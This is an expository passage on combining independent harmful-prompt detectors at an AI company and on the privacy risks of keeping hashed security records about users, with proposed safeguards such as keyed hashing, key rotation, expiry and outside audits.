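Using several independent detectors can make the loss of one less serious. Suppose each of three detectors misses 20% of harmful prompts, their mistakes are unrelated, and the company acts if any of them flags a prompt. Together they miss 0.8% of harmful prompts, or 4% if a hostile deletion makes one detector useless. However, if each wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, the three together wrongly flag about 3%. Real detectors tend to miss the same difficult prompts, so the protection would be weaker than this calculation suggests.

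### The privacy objection to security records

Privacy advocates can reasonably object that a hashed identifier is still personal data. There are about a billion possible UK mobile numbers, and a modern graphics card can hash them all within seconds, so anyone who obtains a list of numbers hashed without a secret key can recover the originals. Adding a key prevents this unless the key also leaks. But the company has the key and can still recognise the person, which is the purpose of the record. It therefore needs a legal ground to keep the hashed identifier, just as it would for the phone number.

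A second objection is that companies may use security records for other purposes. Boozt kept a shopper's details to prevent "misuse", though she had only complained unusually often about quality. An AI company's flagged conversations could include questions about suicide, drugs or politics, many of them flagged by mistake. Staff may want to use the stored conversations to train other products, and police or hackers may try to obtain them.

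A company can reduce these risks by recording every search of the store, letting people challenge a flag, and deleting entries automatically when they expire. It could also hash identifiers with a new secret key each year and destroy old keys on schedule. Without the key, nobody could match that year's hashed identifiers to a person, even in a forgotten backup.

These controls work only if the company follows its own rules, and it may be tempted to relax them to catch more abuse. Outside audits would help. The California audits that begin in 2028 will check how data brokers use their exemptions, but they won't cover the records an AI company keeps about its own users.
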